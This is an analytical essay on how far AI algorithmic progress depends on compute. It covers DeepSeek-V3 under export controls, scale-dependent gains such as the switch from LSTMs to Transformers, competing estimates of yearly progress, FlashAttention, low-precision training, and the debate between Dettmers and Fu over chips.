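DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known example of progress with restricted chips. US export controls kept DeepSeek from buying Nvidia's best hardware, so it trained the model on the H800, which has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and slower links between chips. The final run took 2.788 million GPU hours. Meta used about 30.84 million H100 hours for Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier. Josephson attributes DeepSeek's strong result to better algorithms:

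- **Mixture of experts.** The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only some of them for each token, which saves arithmetic.
- **Multi-head latent attention.** It compresses what the model stores about earlier text, so the chips need less memory.
- **Mixed precision.** Much of the training used 8-bit numbers, which the chips process faster.

The elevenfold difference in GPU hours is an imperfect measure of algorithmic progress, because the two companies used different training data and made different design choices, and the models are not equally good at everything. Meta may have preferred a design that was easier to train and release. Five months of ordinary progress would also account for some of the gap, about 1.5× at Gundlach and colleagues' rate of 2.8× per year or 2.6× at Epoch AI's rate of 10× per year.

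More importantly, the comparison covers only final runs. OKDIARIO's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU* points out that the famous figure of about $5.6 million left out earlier research and experiments. If final runs took the same share of R&D compute at DeepSeek as at MiniMax or Z.ai, compute for the whole effort would have cost about $25 million to $45 million, which is still low by American standards.

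Of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3, 12 came from other organisations, most of them American. The published experiments for the five that DeepSeek developed itself used a total of $5.4 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. The 2,048 H800s that trained the final model could do that much computation in about nine days if they ran at a third of their peak speed.

DeepSeek's work shows that a laboratory can test and combine important new methods with a few thousand restricted chips. It doesn't show that discovery needs little hardware, because those chips together had roughly twice the computing speed that Barnett projects for the median innovation in 2028. No one knows what DeepSeek would have found with ten times as many chips.

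### What Chinese researchers said in 2026

Barnett inferred from his catalogue that US export controls were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because those countries probably already had enough hardware. However, people who run Chinese laboratories mostly describe compute as a serious constraint.

At the January summit, Lin estimated that the United States had 10 to 100 times as much compute as China. He said that OpenAI and others put a huge amount of it into next-generation research, while at Alibaba "just fulfilling delivery requirements already consumes the vast majority of our compute", in ChinaTalk's translation. His complaint is about the number of experiments Alibaba can run, and nothing in it suggests that a typical test is too large for the company's chips. Lin also saw an advantage in scarcity, because it forces teams to design algorithms and infrastructure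 together, whereas rich laboratories can waste GPUs on models that prove useless. Still, he put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake companies like OpenAI and Anthropic within three to five years at 20% or less, according to Mint's *Chinese AI developers say they can’t beat America without better chips*.

Restrictions also use up researchers' time. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* notes that engineers have to adapt models to Chinese-made chips. That leaves them less time to test new ideas. By November, according to Caixin's *分析｜算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (2026), new models were arriving more slowly and several Chinese developers were turning to applications and supporting software for growth. The headline links this to limited compute, but slower releases could have other causes.

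In a leaked transcript of a May meeting with investors, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, says that the main gap with the United States is in computing resources and that talent is not the bottleneck. EFE's *Fundador de DeepSeek señala al acceso a computación como la mayor brecha* reports his estimates that DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies and had achieved comparable results with about a twentieth of their computing power. TechNews' *DeepSeek 創辦人梁文鋒放話華為一年就可擺脫輝達，美中差距只在算力* (2026) reports his view that DeepSeek's compute could support only models of around ten billion parameters. He presumably meant the parameters a model uses for each token, since DeepSeek-V3 has far more in total.

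DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is authentic, as OKDIARIO notes, and a founder raising money to buy chips has an incentive to say he lacks them. Still, his figures are at least roughly plausible. He put DeepSeek's resources at about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series GPUs. Half of OpenAI's estimated capacity at the end of 2025, a rough proxy for its R&D compute, was about 44 times that.

Taken at face value, Liang's numbers imply something he doesn't say. Effective compute grows about 14-fold a year on the rates of Gundlach and colleagues. A laboratory with equally good algorithms and a twentieth of the compute would then be behind by

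$$\frac{\ln 20}{\ln 14} \approx 1.14 \text{ years}$$

or nearly 14 months. That falls within the 12 to 18 months Liang reported, so the shortage of training compute could explain the whole gap. If a shortage of experiments had also left DeepSeek with much worse algorithms, the company should have been further behind. The estimate is crude, and a faster rate of algorithmic progress would leave room for some disadvantage in algorithms.

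But having good algorithms doesn't necessarily mean that DeepSeek could have discovered them with so little compute. Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, told the January summit that Chinese teams can usually reproduce an approach within months once someone has shown that it works. He thinks they lack people willing to explore ideas that may fail. Laboratories elsewhere may have run many of the failed experiments that DeepSeek was able to skip.

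## Why some algorithmic gains appear only with more compute

A laboratory that copies a known method skips the experiments behind it but may still need a lot of compute to benefit from it. Hanson gave the example of an algorithm that is in textbooks but isn't worth using until computers are fast enough. Similarly, some neural network methods have a larger advantage in larger training runs.

A method's compute-equivalent gain can vary with the amount of compute used, so a single number cannot describe it. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore define the gain as a function, $f(C)$. If the old method reaches some level of performance with compute $C$, the new one reaches it with $C/f(C)$. A method is scale-invariant if $f(C)$ is constant and scale-dependent if it changes with $C$.

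### How the gain grows

Suppose the loss above the floor falls as $k_1 C^{-a}$ with the old method and as $k_2 C^{-b}$ with the new one. The two methods perform equally well when

$$k_2\left(\frac{C}{f}\right)^{-b} = k_1 C^{-a}$$

Solving for $f$ gives

$$f(C) = \left(\frac{k_1}{k_2}\right)^{1/b} C^{\,1-a/b}$$

If $a$ and $b$ are equal, $C$ drops out and the gain is constant. If $b$ is larger, the gain keeps growing with compute for as long as both curves hold. For example, with $a = 0.08$ and $b = 0.10$, $f$ grows as $C^{0.2}$. If compute grows 4.1× a year, measured efficiency rises by $4.1^{0.2} \approx 1.33$× a year even without new ideas.

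The formula also implies that the new method is worse below some size. The table assumes that the two methods are equally good at $10^{20}$ FLOP.

| Compute used by the old method (FLOP) | Gain from the new method |
|---|---|
| $10^{18}$ | 0.4× |
| $10^{20}$ | 1× |
| $10^{22}$ | 2.5× |
| $10^{25}$ | 10× |

A researcher who tested the new method only at $10^{18}$ FLOP would reject it, because it needs 2.5 times as much compute as the old one at that scale. Testing at several scales could prevent this, since the gain rises about 1.6× with every tenfold increase in compute, but random variation between runs might hide the trend.

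In these formulas, $C$ is the old method's compute. Analysts usually know how much compute a new model used and ask how much the old method would have needed. The gain grows a little faster when measured against the new model's compute, with an exponent of $b/a - 1$, or 0.25 in this example.

### From LSTMs to Transformers

*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and his co-authors set out to explain this estimate in a paper they released in November 2025 and have since revised. Three of them also wrote *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, the source of the growth rates in the growth identity.

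In an ablation study, researchers started with a small Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, undid one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Improvement | Gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW, which adapts the size of each parameter's adjustment | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding, a newer way to represent word order | 1.44× |
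| SwiGLU, a newer function inside each layer | 1.17× |
| Different schedules for shrinking the adjustments during training | under 1.05× |

These gains do not multiply. Based on their individual results, four changes made since 2017 should together give a 3.55× gain, but a Transformer without any of them needed only 1.33 times as much compute. Gundlach and his co-authors suggest that an old component fits badly into a modern design, so swapping in just one does more harm than using the whole older design.

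Measured together, all the tested changes made since the LSTM, the leading design for language models before the Transformer, gave a gain of 7.9×. Multiplying by published estimates for mixture of experts (2×), better data (3×) and better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.6×) brings the total to about 76×. That leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

The team trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes to look for the rest. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and stores information from earlier tokens in a fixed-size summary, whereas a Transformer can use every earlier token directly. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter target of 4.4.

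The fitted exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer. By the formulas above, the gain grows as the LSTM's compute raised to the power 0.28, or equivalently the Transformer's compute raised to the power 0.39. A Transformer without the four newer changes had an exponent of 0.089, so those changes hardly affected the exponent. The choice between AdamW and an older procedure also made little difference to the exponent.

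### Parameters or training text

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most additional compute to make models larger. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues showed that model size and the amount of text should grow in about equal proportion. This rule is named after their model, Chinchilla.

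Gundlach and his co-authors take $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP as the typical training compute of notable models in 2023. For that much compute, Kaplan's formulas give a model with 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues recommend roughly 20 tokens per parameter, and at that ratio the same compute would train a model with 10 billion parameters on about 210 billion tokens.

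The Gundlach paper derives a formula for how much compute the better division saves. The savings are about 1.2× at $10^{20}$ FLOP, 3.7× at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ and 18× at $10^{24}$. This helps explain why the mistake lasted two years. It wasted little compute until training runs became large, and finding it took many expensive runs. The calculation assumes that developers followed Kaplan's advice, and for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they did.

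At the 2023 level of compute, the team attributes a gain of 352× to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, 3.7× to a better balance between parameters and text, and 2.6× to all the scale-invariant changes combined. Together these multiply to about 3,360×. The first two gains depend on scale, and they account for 88% of the total when measured in logarithms. The total falls short of 22,000× by a factor of 6.5, which better data or untested methods might explain.

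### How far the result stretches

The models in these experiments were tiny. The Transformers had about 1.6 to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had at most 20.5 million. At the team's 40 tokens per parameter, training the largest Transformer took about $2 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP. The 2023 figure comes from extending the fitted lines to a training run about 65,000 times larger.

Small errors in the exponents have a large effect over that distance. When the team changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured loss at $10^{16}$ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain throughout that range.

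The comparison may understate how well LSTMs scale, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and little time on LSTMs. Better settings might make the LSTM's curve steeper. But the comparison probably also understates the Transformer's advantage from using distant context, because the team trained on passages of only 128 tokens.

A 2021 study of speech models also found that Transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs. At 2017 levels of compute, the extrapolated gain is 77×, reasonably close to the 60× in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. But several earlier studies found that changing a network's design or training procedure hardly affected how fast it improved with scale. The Transformer's advantage still seems likely to grow with compute, but the 3,360× figure is only a rough reconstruction.

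### Progress depends on the starting point

If a laboratory trained the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, with 4.1 times as much compute each time, its algorithms would seem to improve 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, because an LSTM would fall further behind at each new size. Measured against an ordinary Transformer, the gain would stay at 2× (if it does not depend on scale), so the same algorithms would show no improvement from year to year.

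The growth identity used 2.8× a year for algorithms. If 1.63× of that came from scaling up known methods, new ideas and better data would supply only about 1.7× a year. Algorithmic progress would then slow to that rate if training compute stopped growing.

A stall in chips alone would have a much smaller effect. If compute growth fell from 4.1× to 3.15× a year, as in the earlier example, the contribution from scaling would fall from 1.63× to about 1.49×, which would slow algorithmic progress from 2.8× to about 2.6× a year. So even a strong form of scale dependence fits the weaker readings of Dettmers's argument better than the strongest one.

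The older estimate may not contain such a large contribution from scaling. A commenter on a later analysis by Steven Byrnes pointed out that the estimate's data include many models from after 2018, trained at different times with different amounts of compute. If newer models had been no better than older ones of the same size, the estimate should have shown little progress. But newer models also tended to be larger, which makes the effects of better algorithms and larger scale hard to separate. Anson Ho, the estimate's lead author, has since acknowledged in Epoch AI's newsletter that such statistical methods mostly assume that algorithmic gains don't depend on scale.

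Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) also compares efficiency gains with and without compute growth, based on the first version of the Gundlach paper. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold if compute grew as it actually did, but only 155-fold if it stayed at $10^{18}$ FLOP. These gains correspond to doubling times of about 7 and 13 months. Almost all of the smaller gain came from the one-time switch to Transformers.

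### Methods that make large models possible

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had already proposed a similar distinction. They call a method compute-independent if it gives similar gains at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it helps little or does harm at low compute but helps a lot at high compute.

Sanderson and his co-authors sorted well-known methods mostly by reading published results. The original Transformer paper, for example, compared models that translate English into French. The best earlier model took $7.7 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP to train, and a Transformer matched it with $3.3 \times 10^{18}$, a gain of more than 20×. A comparison with a larger Transformer gives about 50×. Sanderson and his co-authors also classed mixture of experts and sparse attention as compute-dependent. Mixture of experts had a gain of about 7×. Sparse attention,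 which lets each token look back at only some of the earlier ones, had a gain of 5× to 7×.

They then tested several methods on small models. Three compute-independent methods (layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention) produced a combined gain of up to 3.5×. The compute-dependent methods made the smallest models worse and had roughly no net effect as the models grew. Josephson, one of the team, concludes that compute-dependent methods supplied perhaps 99% of past gains, but he gives no calculation for that figure.

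These tests are weaker evidence than the title suggests. The team trained models at only two sizes, both small, so it did not observe the large gains that define a compute-dependent method. In addition, FlashAttention saves time by moving less data, without reducing the number of operations, so strictly it should not count towards a gain measured in FLOP.

The category also includes methods that work in different ways. A Transformer turns extra compute into lower loss more effectively than an LSTM does. Multi-query attention removes an obstacle that small models don't have, which is the size of the KV cache, the stored data on earlier text. Each layer of a Transformer has many "heads" that normally keep separate entries in this cache, but with multi-query attention they share one set.

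For a small model with 12 layers and 768 numbers per layer, the ordinary method stores two sets of 768 numbers in each layer for every token. At two bytes per number, a text of 1,024 tokens takes up about 38 megabytes, which is negligible. A model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per layer needs about 262 gigabytes for a text of 100,000 tokens, more than three H100s can hold. If each layer has 64 heads, sharing the stored numbers among them cuts that to about 4 gigabytes. Sharing hardly changes the loss per FLOP, so a measure based on training compute shows almost no gain, but it can determine whether a company can offer the model at all.

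Many improvements to model design may be of this kind. Patel and Han (2026) argue in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* that such improvements mainly made larger amounts of compute usable. Large training runs can become unstable, run out of memory or spend too long moving data, and researchers have found ways to prevent each of these problems. If the old method fails at a given size, $f(C)$ is undefined there.

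If compute grew more slowly, laboratories would get less use out of methods that work only at larger sizes, but they would also run into fewer new obstacles. Engineers who now spend their time keeping ever larger runs stable could work on something else.

It can be unclear whether a method's gain depends on scale, as with mixture of experts. The Gundlach team counts it as a constant gain of 2×. Forethought cites one study that estimates 7× at $10^{22}$ FLOP and another that estimates 20× at $10^{20}$, and in both the gain keeps growing with compute. The 20× estimate is for a run with a hundredth of the compute, so at equal compute the two estimates would differ by much more than a factor of three. If either study is right that the gain grows with compute, scale-dependent methods account for more than 88% of the reconstructed gain.

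### How fast algorithms have improved since the Transformer

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, concludes from the Gundlach results that changes to the core learning method, excluding the Transformer and the correction to Kaplan's rule, have improved training efficiency by perhaps 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year. He puts better data, methods for handling long texts, hardware-specific tuning and reasoning in separate categories. He considers most of these important but does not think they add up to a steady exponential improvement in algorithms.

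As a check, he looked at nanochat, a small open model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy. Karpathy reports that it matches GPT-2's score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving might break down as follows:

- 6× from cheaper hardware
- 5× from better learning methods
- 2.5× from tuning the software to the hardware
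- 8× from better data

Only the total and the hardware trend come from outside evidence. Byrnes chose the other factors to show that his account could fit, and he says he has no experience of training language models. The example still shows that people can reach an old level of performance far more cheaply without a larger training run. If he is right about the hardware, the remaining 100-fold saving over seven years comes to about 1.9× a year.

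A critic replied that the Gundlach team had tested only six innovations, while recent models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 use dozens of others. A co-author answered that the paper covers only 2012 to 2023 and that many of those methods came later. Byrnes's first version gave an estimate of 3× to 5×, which he raised to 10× after such comments.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) reports much faster progress. Old and new models are rarely run on the same tests, so the researchers combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale. On this scale, a model's expected score depends on the difference between its capability and the test's difficulty. They then compared how much training compute different models needed to reach the same capability. Depending on the method, their central estimate was that the compute needed fell by a factor of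 6, 10 or 20 a year.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, where Barnett works, measures how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. For each capability level on a widely used index, it fits a line through the models that set a new record for the least training compute. The median line shows compute falling 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gives about 60-fold.

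The table compares these estimates with the slower ones. The ranges reflect different kinds of uncertainty, and those in the first three rows come from Epoch AI's summary.

| Source | What it measures | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Ho and colleagues, statistical model | Mostly pretraining | 6× | 2× to 50× |
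| Ho and colleagues, direct comparison | Mostly pretraining | 10× | 2× to 400× |
| MIRI | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023, partly extrapolated | 2.1× | 1.8× to 2.6× |
| Patel and Han | Public designs and data, 2019–2025, small runs | 1.57× | 1.49× to 1.65× |
| Byrnes | Core learning methods since 2018 | 1.3× | none given |

The fastest estimates rest on very noisy data. In MIRI's detailed results, the rate is 2.1× a year for one capability level and almost 30,000× for another. Epoch AI illustrates how this happens with GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold saving every month for a year would multiply to $5^{12}$, or about 244 million-fold.

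A critic of the MIRI estimate also noted that developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks, and that reasoning models shift some compute from training to use. He still thought catch-up progress was faster than 3× a year. MIRI itself expects about 20× overall.

Scale dependence can't explain these fast catch-up rates. Suppose developers kept using the same methods and only made their runs larger. They would reach new levels of capability, but the compute needed to reach last year's level would not change, so the MIRI method would show no progress. The savings must come from new methods, better data, copying from larger models, or scores that overstate what the newer models can do.

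Distillation trains a small model to copy a larger one, so it still depends on the hardware needed to train the larger model. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's performance while using 3% of its training compute. If the largest models stopped improving, small ones could keep catching up for a while but would eventually have no better models to copy. The rapid progress of small models is therefore weak evidence that AI could keep advancing at the same rate without more compute.

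### Gains from data

Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Patel and Han tested this by training models with seven generations of public model designs on seven generations of public data, from 2019 to 2025. At $10^{19}$ FLOP, the newest data gave a 12× gain and the newest design gave a 3.7× gain.

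They describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent. If the gains multiplied, the total would be about 44×, but the measured yearly rate of 1.57× implies only about 15× over six years. Like the Gundlach ablations, this suggests that estimating a total from separate improvements overstates their combined effect. The result also depends on the tests, which were mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. One varied dataset that includes scientific papers and code did worse than the older data, probably because such tests measure little of what it adds.

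Gains from choosing better data may shrink as compute grows. A small model can store only a limited amount, so poor text wastes much of its capacity, while a large model has capacity left over. Large models also need far more text. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of $10^{19}$ FLOP uses about 6 billion tokens and a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP about 18 trillion. If strict filtering left only 1 trillion good tokens, the larger run would have to use each one about 18 times, and Patel and Han report that heavy repetition works worse than adding lower-quality text. Forethought cites another paper which concludes that not filtering at all is best with enough compute.

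If that is right, slower growth in compute would do little harm to this kind of progress, and might prolong it. But the evidence covers only part of the data problem, because Patel and Han did not test synthetic text or material written by paid experts, and most of their collections were drawn from the same web pages. Some theoretical work suggests that choosing data well enough could make loss fall faster with compute, and then the gain would grow with scale.

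### Post-training and reasoning

Post-training covers everything developers do after a model has learned to predict text. According to Epoch AI, individual post-training techniques have usually helped as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 30, and the first reasoning models' gains on science and mathematics tests were equivalent to multiplying it by roughly 10. But companies publish little about how much compute post-training uses, so nobody has a reliable trend.

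Some algorithmic gains likely depend on scale because reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes succeeds. A model that solves a problem in one of five attempts needs about 100 attempts to produce 20 successes to learn from, while one that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts needs about 200,000. Epoch AI suggests that reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on GPT-2 but became valuable for models the size of GPT-4.

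Forethought cites several studies in which reinforcement learning on small models levelled off well below what larger models achieved. It thinks the gains from reinforcement learning probably depend strongly on scale, but finds no conclusive evidence. A clean experiment would be difficult because reinforcement learning comes after several other stages of training, all of which affect the result. The main benefit of reinforcement learning may also be better performance on unfamiliar tasks, which researchers don't know how to measure well.

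However, Epoch AI noted in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was a more likely explanation than methods that depend on scale. This is compatible with reinforcement learning needing a model above a certain level, as long as it does not need ever larger models after that. Today's leading models are already far above GPT-2's level, so developers could keep improving them with reinforcement learning for some time even if training runs stopped growing.

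## How chip design shapes algorithms, and how much existing chips have left to give

A laboratory can make up for slow chips by buying more of them, but having more of the same chips still favours the same methods. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses the term "hardware lottery" for when a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals.

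Hooker's main example is neural networks. Researchers invented the standard procedure for training them in 1963 and reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. A form of AlexNet's design existed by 1982, but few people took deep networks seriously until about three decades later. Hooker largely blames the delay on the general-purpose processors of the time, which worked through instructions in sequence and fetched all their data through one narrow channel. GPUs, built for graphics, could do many simple operations at once. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

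Programming languages had a similar effect. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, most AI researchers tried to write down knowledge as logical rules, which suited the popular languages LISP and Prolog. Neural networks were awkward to write in either.

Hooker thinks specialised chips make unusual ideas even more expensive to pursue. Capsule networks, an image-recognition design from 2017, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and on Google's TPUs, which mainly multiply matrices. Developers also adapt established designs to particular chips. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel, an analyst, says that DeepSeek shaped its model's experts for Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, and that the model runs poorly on TPUs.

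Hooker acknowledges that nobody can test how history would have gone with different chips, and capsule networks might have disappointed on any hardware. Slower GPU progress could even help neglected ideas. Hooker says specialised chips used to be a poor investment because the next general-purpose processor would soon catch up with them. If GPUs stopped improving, companies building unusual chips would have longer to recover their costs. But they would still need customers, and Hooker notes that a new chip pays off only if its use lasts more than three years.

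### FlashAttention

In a Transformer, attention lets each token draw on information from other tokens. The model calculates a score for each pair of tokens, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses the weights to average the information. A text of 1,024 tokens needs about a million scores for each attention head.

Standard programs write all these scores to HBM, read them back to calculate the weights, write the weights and read those back too. The small memories beside an A100's arithmetic units deliver data about ten times as fast as HBM, but each holds only 192 kilobytes. Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, rearranged the calculation to use the small memories:

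1. The chip loads a block of tokens into a small memory.
2. It calculates the scores for that block and a partial average, without writing the scores to HBM.
3. It moves to the next block and combines the new result with the old one.
4. During training, it recalculates the scores when it needs them again instead of storing them.

The third step is difficult because each weight depends on all the scores. A token's weight is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of all the exponentials, and the chip doesn't know that sum until it reaches the last block. But it can correct earlier results as it goes. Suppose the first block has scores of 1 and 2 and the second has scores of 3 and 0. The exponentials add up to 10.1 in the first block and 21.1 in the second. The chip can average each block separately, then give the first average 32% of the weight and the second 68%. This is exactly the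 answer it would have reached with all four scores at once. (The real program also subtracts the largest score so far, to keep the exponentials from growing too large.)

Dao and colleagues measured the effect on attention in a version of GPT-2, running on an A100:

| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (billions of operations) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Data moved to and from HBM (gigabytes) | 40.3 | 4.4 |
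| Time (milliseconds) | 41.7 | 7.3 |

FlashAttention was 5.7 times as fast as standard attention even though it did 13% more arithmetic. Earlier methods had approximated attention to reduce arithmetic, but many were no faster in practice because their designs didn't account for the time spent moving data.

For a whole model, the speedup depended on the baseline. Dao and colleagues trained GPT-2 three times as fast as common implementations did, but they trained another model, BERT, only 15% faster than a record-setting run that engineers had presumably tuned carefully. The BERT comparison also used shorter texts, on which attention accounts for less of the computation.

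FlashAttention's main techniques were well established, and the A100 had been on sale for two years when it appeared, so slower chip progress would not have prevented its discovery. FlashAttention also leaves fewer improvements to find, because Dao and colleagues proved that no exact attention method can fundamentally improve on its memory traffic across all sizes of on-chip memory.

According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the newer Blackwell chips doubled the speed of matrix multiplication, but the units that calculate exponentials improved less, so exponentials and on-chip data movement became the bottleneck. FlashAttention-4, released in 2026, approximates exponentials with simpler arithmetic and overlaps more of the steps. *GPU-Tile-Sim* (2026) found in simulations that FlashAttention-4 outperforms FlashAttention-3 on Blackwell, because the older version was designed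 around Hopper.

Once engineers have adapted the software to a chip, further gains are smaller. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) reports an average improvement of 7.3% over FlashAttention-4 across 24 test cases on the same chip, although one of the four types of calculation became 1.5% slower. A second benchmark showed gains of 13% and 24%, so the software could still be improved, but by far less than the original 5.7×.

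The series has also helped the Transformer compete with rival architectures. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) notes that exact attention is now competitive in speed with approximate methods. In a software version of Hooker's lottery, a researcher proposing an alternative has to beat a program that specialists have tuned for years.

### Training with fewer bits

Low-precision training depends on chip features more directly. In a typical step, the program rounds the parameters and inputs to 8 or 4 bits. The chip multiplies them in that format and adds up the products at higher precision. The program then calculates the adjustments and applies them to a more precise copy of the parameters.

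Without that copy, training could stall. In one common 8-bit format, the next number above 1 is 1.125. If a training step raises a parameter from 1 to 1.001, the result rounds back to 1, so a thousand such steps would change nothing. The precise copy keeps these small changes, which add up until they are large enough to change the 8-bit value.

On a chip that cannot multiply 4-bit numbers directly, the program has to convert them to a larger format first, so using 4-bit numbers saves memory but not arithmetic. The chip must also handle the scale factors shared within small groups of numbers, and the requirements for doing so vary with precision, according to *MpFA* (2026). Software must support the format too. According to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekV4 16T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance*, DeepSeek released a model with a mix of 4-bit and 8-bit parameters that did not work on AMD's MI355X chip on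 the first day, so testers had to use a version entirely in 8 bits.

Even with full support, doubling the speed of multiplication does not double the speed of training. If multiplication takes 70% of the training time, doubling its speed cuts the total to 65% of the original, a gain of about 1.5×. Doubling it again cuts the total to 47.5%, a further gain of only about 1.4×.

This source of software gains will therefore shrink if new chips stop adding number formats, and few smaller formats are left to add. But laboratories don't yet make full use of the 4-bit arithmetic that their chips already support. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) cites a paper from the same year on keeping 4-bit pretraining stable, so researchers were still working on the problem well after Blackwell's release.

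Software research also shapes chip design. Dettmers says that Nvidia eventually built all of his findings on low-precision inference into Blackwell. But he left the field in August 2024, partly because he thought efficiency research had reached diminishing returns. That he gave up an established career is some evidence that he believes this, though he also found coding agents more promising.

### Whether the Transformer is close to optimal

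Dettmers bases his claim about the Transformer on the resources it takes to move data. A network has to process information locally, which a Transformer does in its ordinary layers, and gather information from further away, which it does with attention. He thinks both work in about the simplest way possible. He says research may improve how a network gathers information, but he expects diminishing returns. State-space models, the best-known alternative, address the same gathering problem as attention, so he expects very little from them.

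Like an LSTM, a state-space model keeps a fixed-size summary of the text. How much this can save depends on the text's length. The table shows the arithmetic needed to write one more token with the 80-layer model from the KV cache example, which would have about 64 billion parameters.

| Earlier tokens | Arithmetic with parameters (billion FLOP) | Arithmetic comparing tokens (billion FLOP) | Share spent comparing tokens |
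|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 129 | 2.6 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 129 | 26 | 17% |
| 100,000 | 129 | 262 | 67% |
| 1,000,000 | 129 | 2,621 | 95% |

Even a replacement for these comparisons that required no arithmetic would save only 2% of the total arithmetic with 1,000 earlier tokens. With 100,000, it could save two-thirds of the arithmetic and most of the memory for the KV cache. Dettmers's view is therefore plausible for short texts but much less so for long ones, which AI agents produce in large quantities.

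Some developers now combine the two approaches. Huang (2026) describes Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra as a hybrid of attention and Mamba, a type of state-space model, and the notes for *The End of GPU Scaling?* mention state-space methods "already showing up in real systems". This adoption shows that state-space methods are useful, but not that they are much better than attention. The hybrids keep some attention, presumably because a fixed-size summary loses details that the model needs later.

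The modest gains that Gundlach and his co-authors measured from newer Transformer designs partly support Dettmers. Even Patel and Han's larger estimate works out to only about 24% a year. Mixture of experts may have helped more. Dettmers could count it as a version of the Transformer, but then his claim would be little guide to how much designs can still improve.

Also, a design that suits Nvidia's chips may not be the best one that physics allows. Moving data over long distances uses energy on any chip, so part of his argument applies beyond Nvidia's. But he doesn't calculate the physical optimum, and nearly all the evidence that Transformers are efficient comes from hardware and software tuned for them. Hooker points out that the brain runs on about as much energy as an electric shaver and learns by different rules. This is a reason to doubt that the search is nearly over, though it doesn't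 provide a better network design.

Even a perfect design would leave room for progress in other areas. In January 2026, Dettmers described how his team built a coding agent with 32 GPUs, and later 96, mainly by finding a cheaper way to generate training data. The team reports that its 32-billion-parameter model matched or beat the larger model that generated the data when both worked on code the new model had trained on. Someone else had trained the larger model, so the result doesn't show that progress needs little compute overall.

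### Dan Fu's reply

Dan Fu, one of the lead developers of FlashAttention, replied to Dettmers in *Yes, AGI Can Happen* in December 2025. According to Together AI, he estimates that leading training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often achieve only about 20% utilisation, and that inference often achieves less than 10%. Together AI sells AI computing and employs Fu to make it faster, so it benefits if customers believe that better software can greatly improve performance.

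If a laboratory raised utilisation from 20% to 50%, it would get 2.5 times as much computation from the same chips. In the growth identity, this has the same effect as a 2.5-fold rise in price-performance. Chips that improve 1.4× a year would take

$$\frac{\ln 2.5}{\ln 1.4} \approx 2.7 \text{ years}$$

to provide the same gain. Spread over three years, it would add about 1.36× a year and almost make up for a complete stall in chip progress. But the laboratory could do this only once. Going from 50% to a perfect 100% would add another 2×, and after that nothing would remain. Some of the improvement would also have happened anyway, and that part cannot count as compensation for slower chips.

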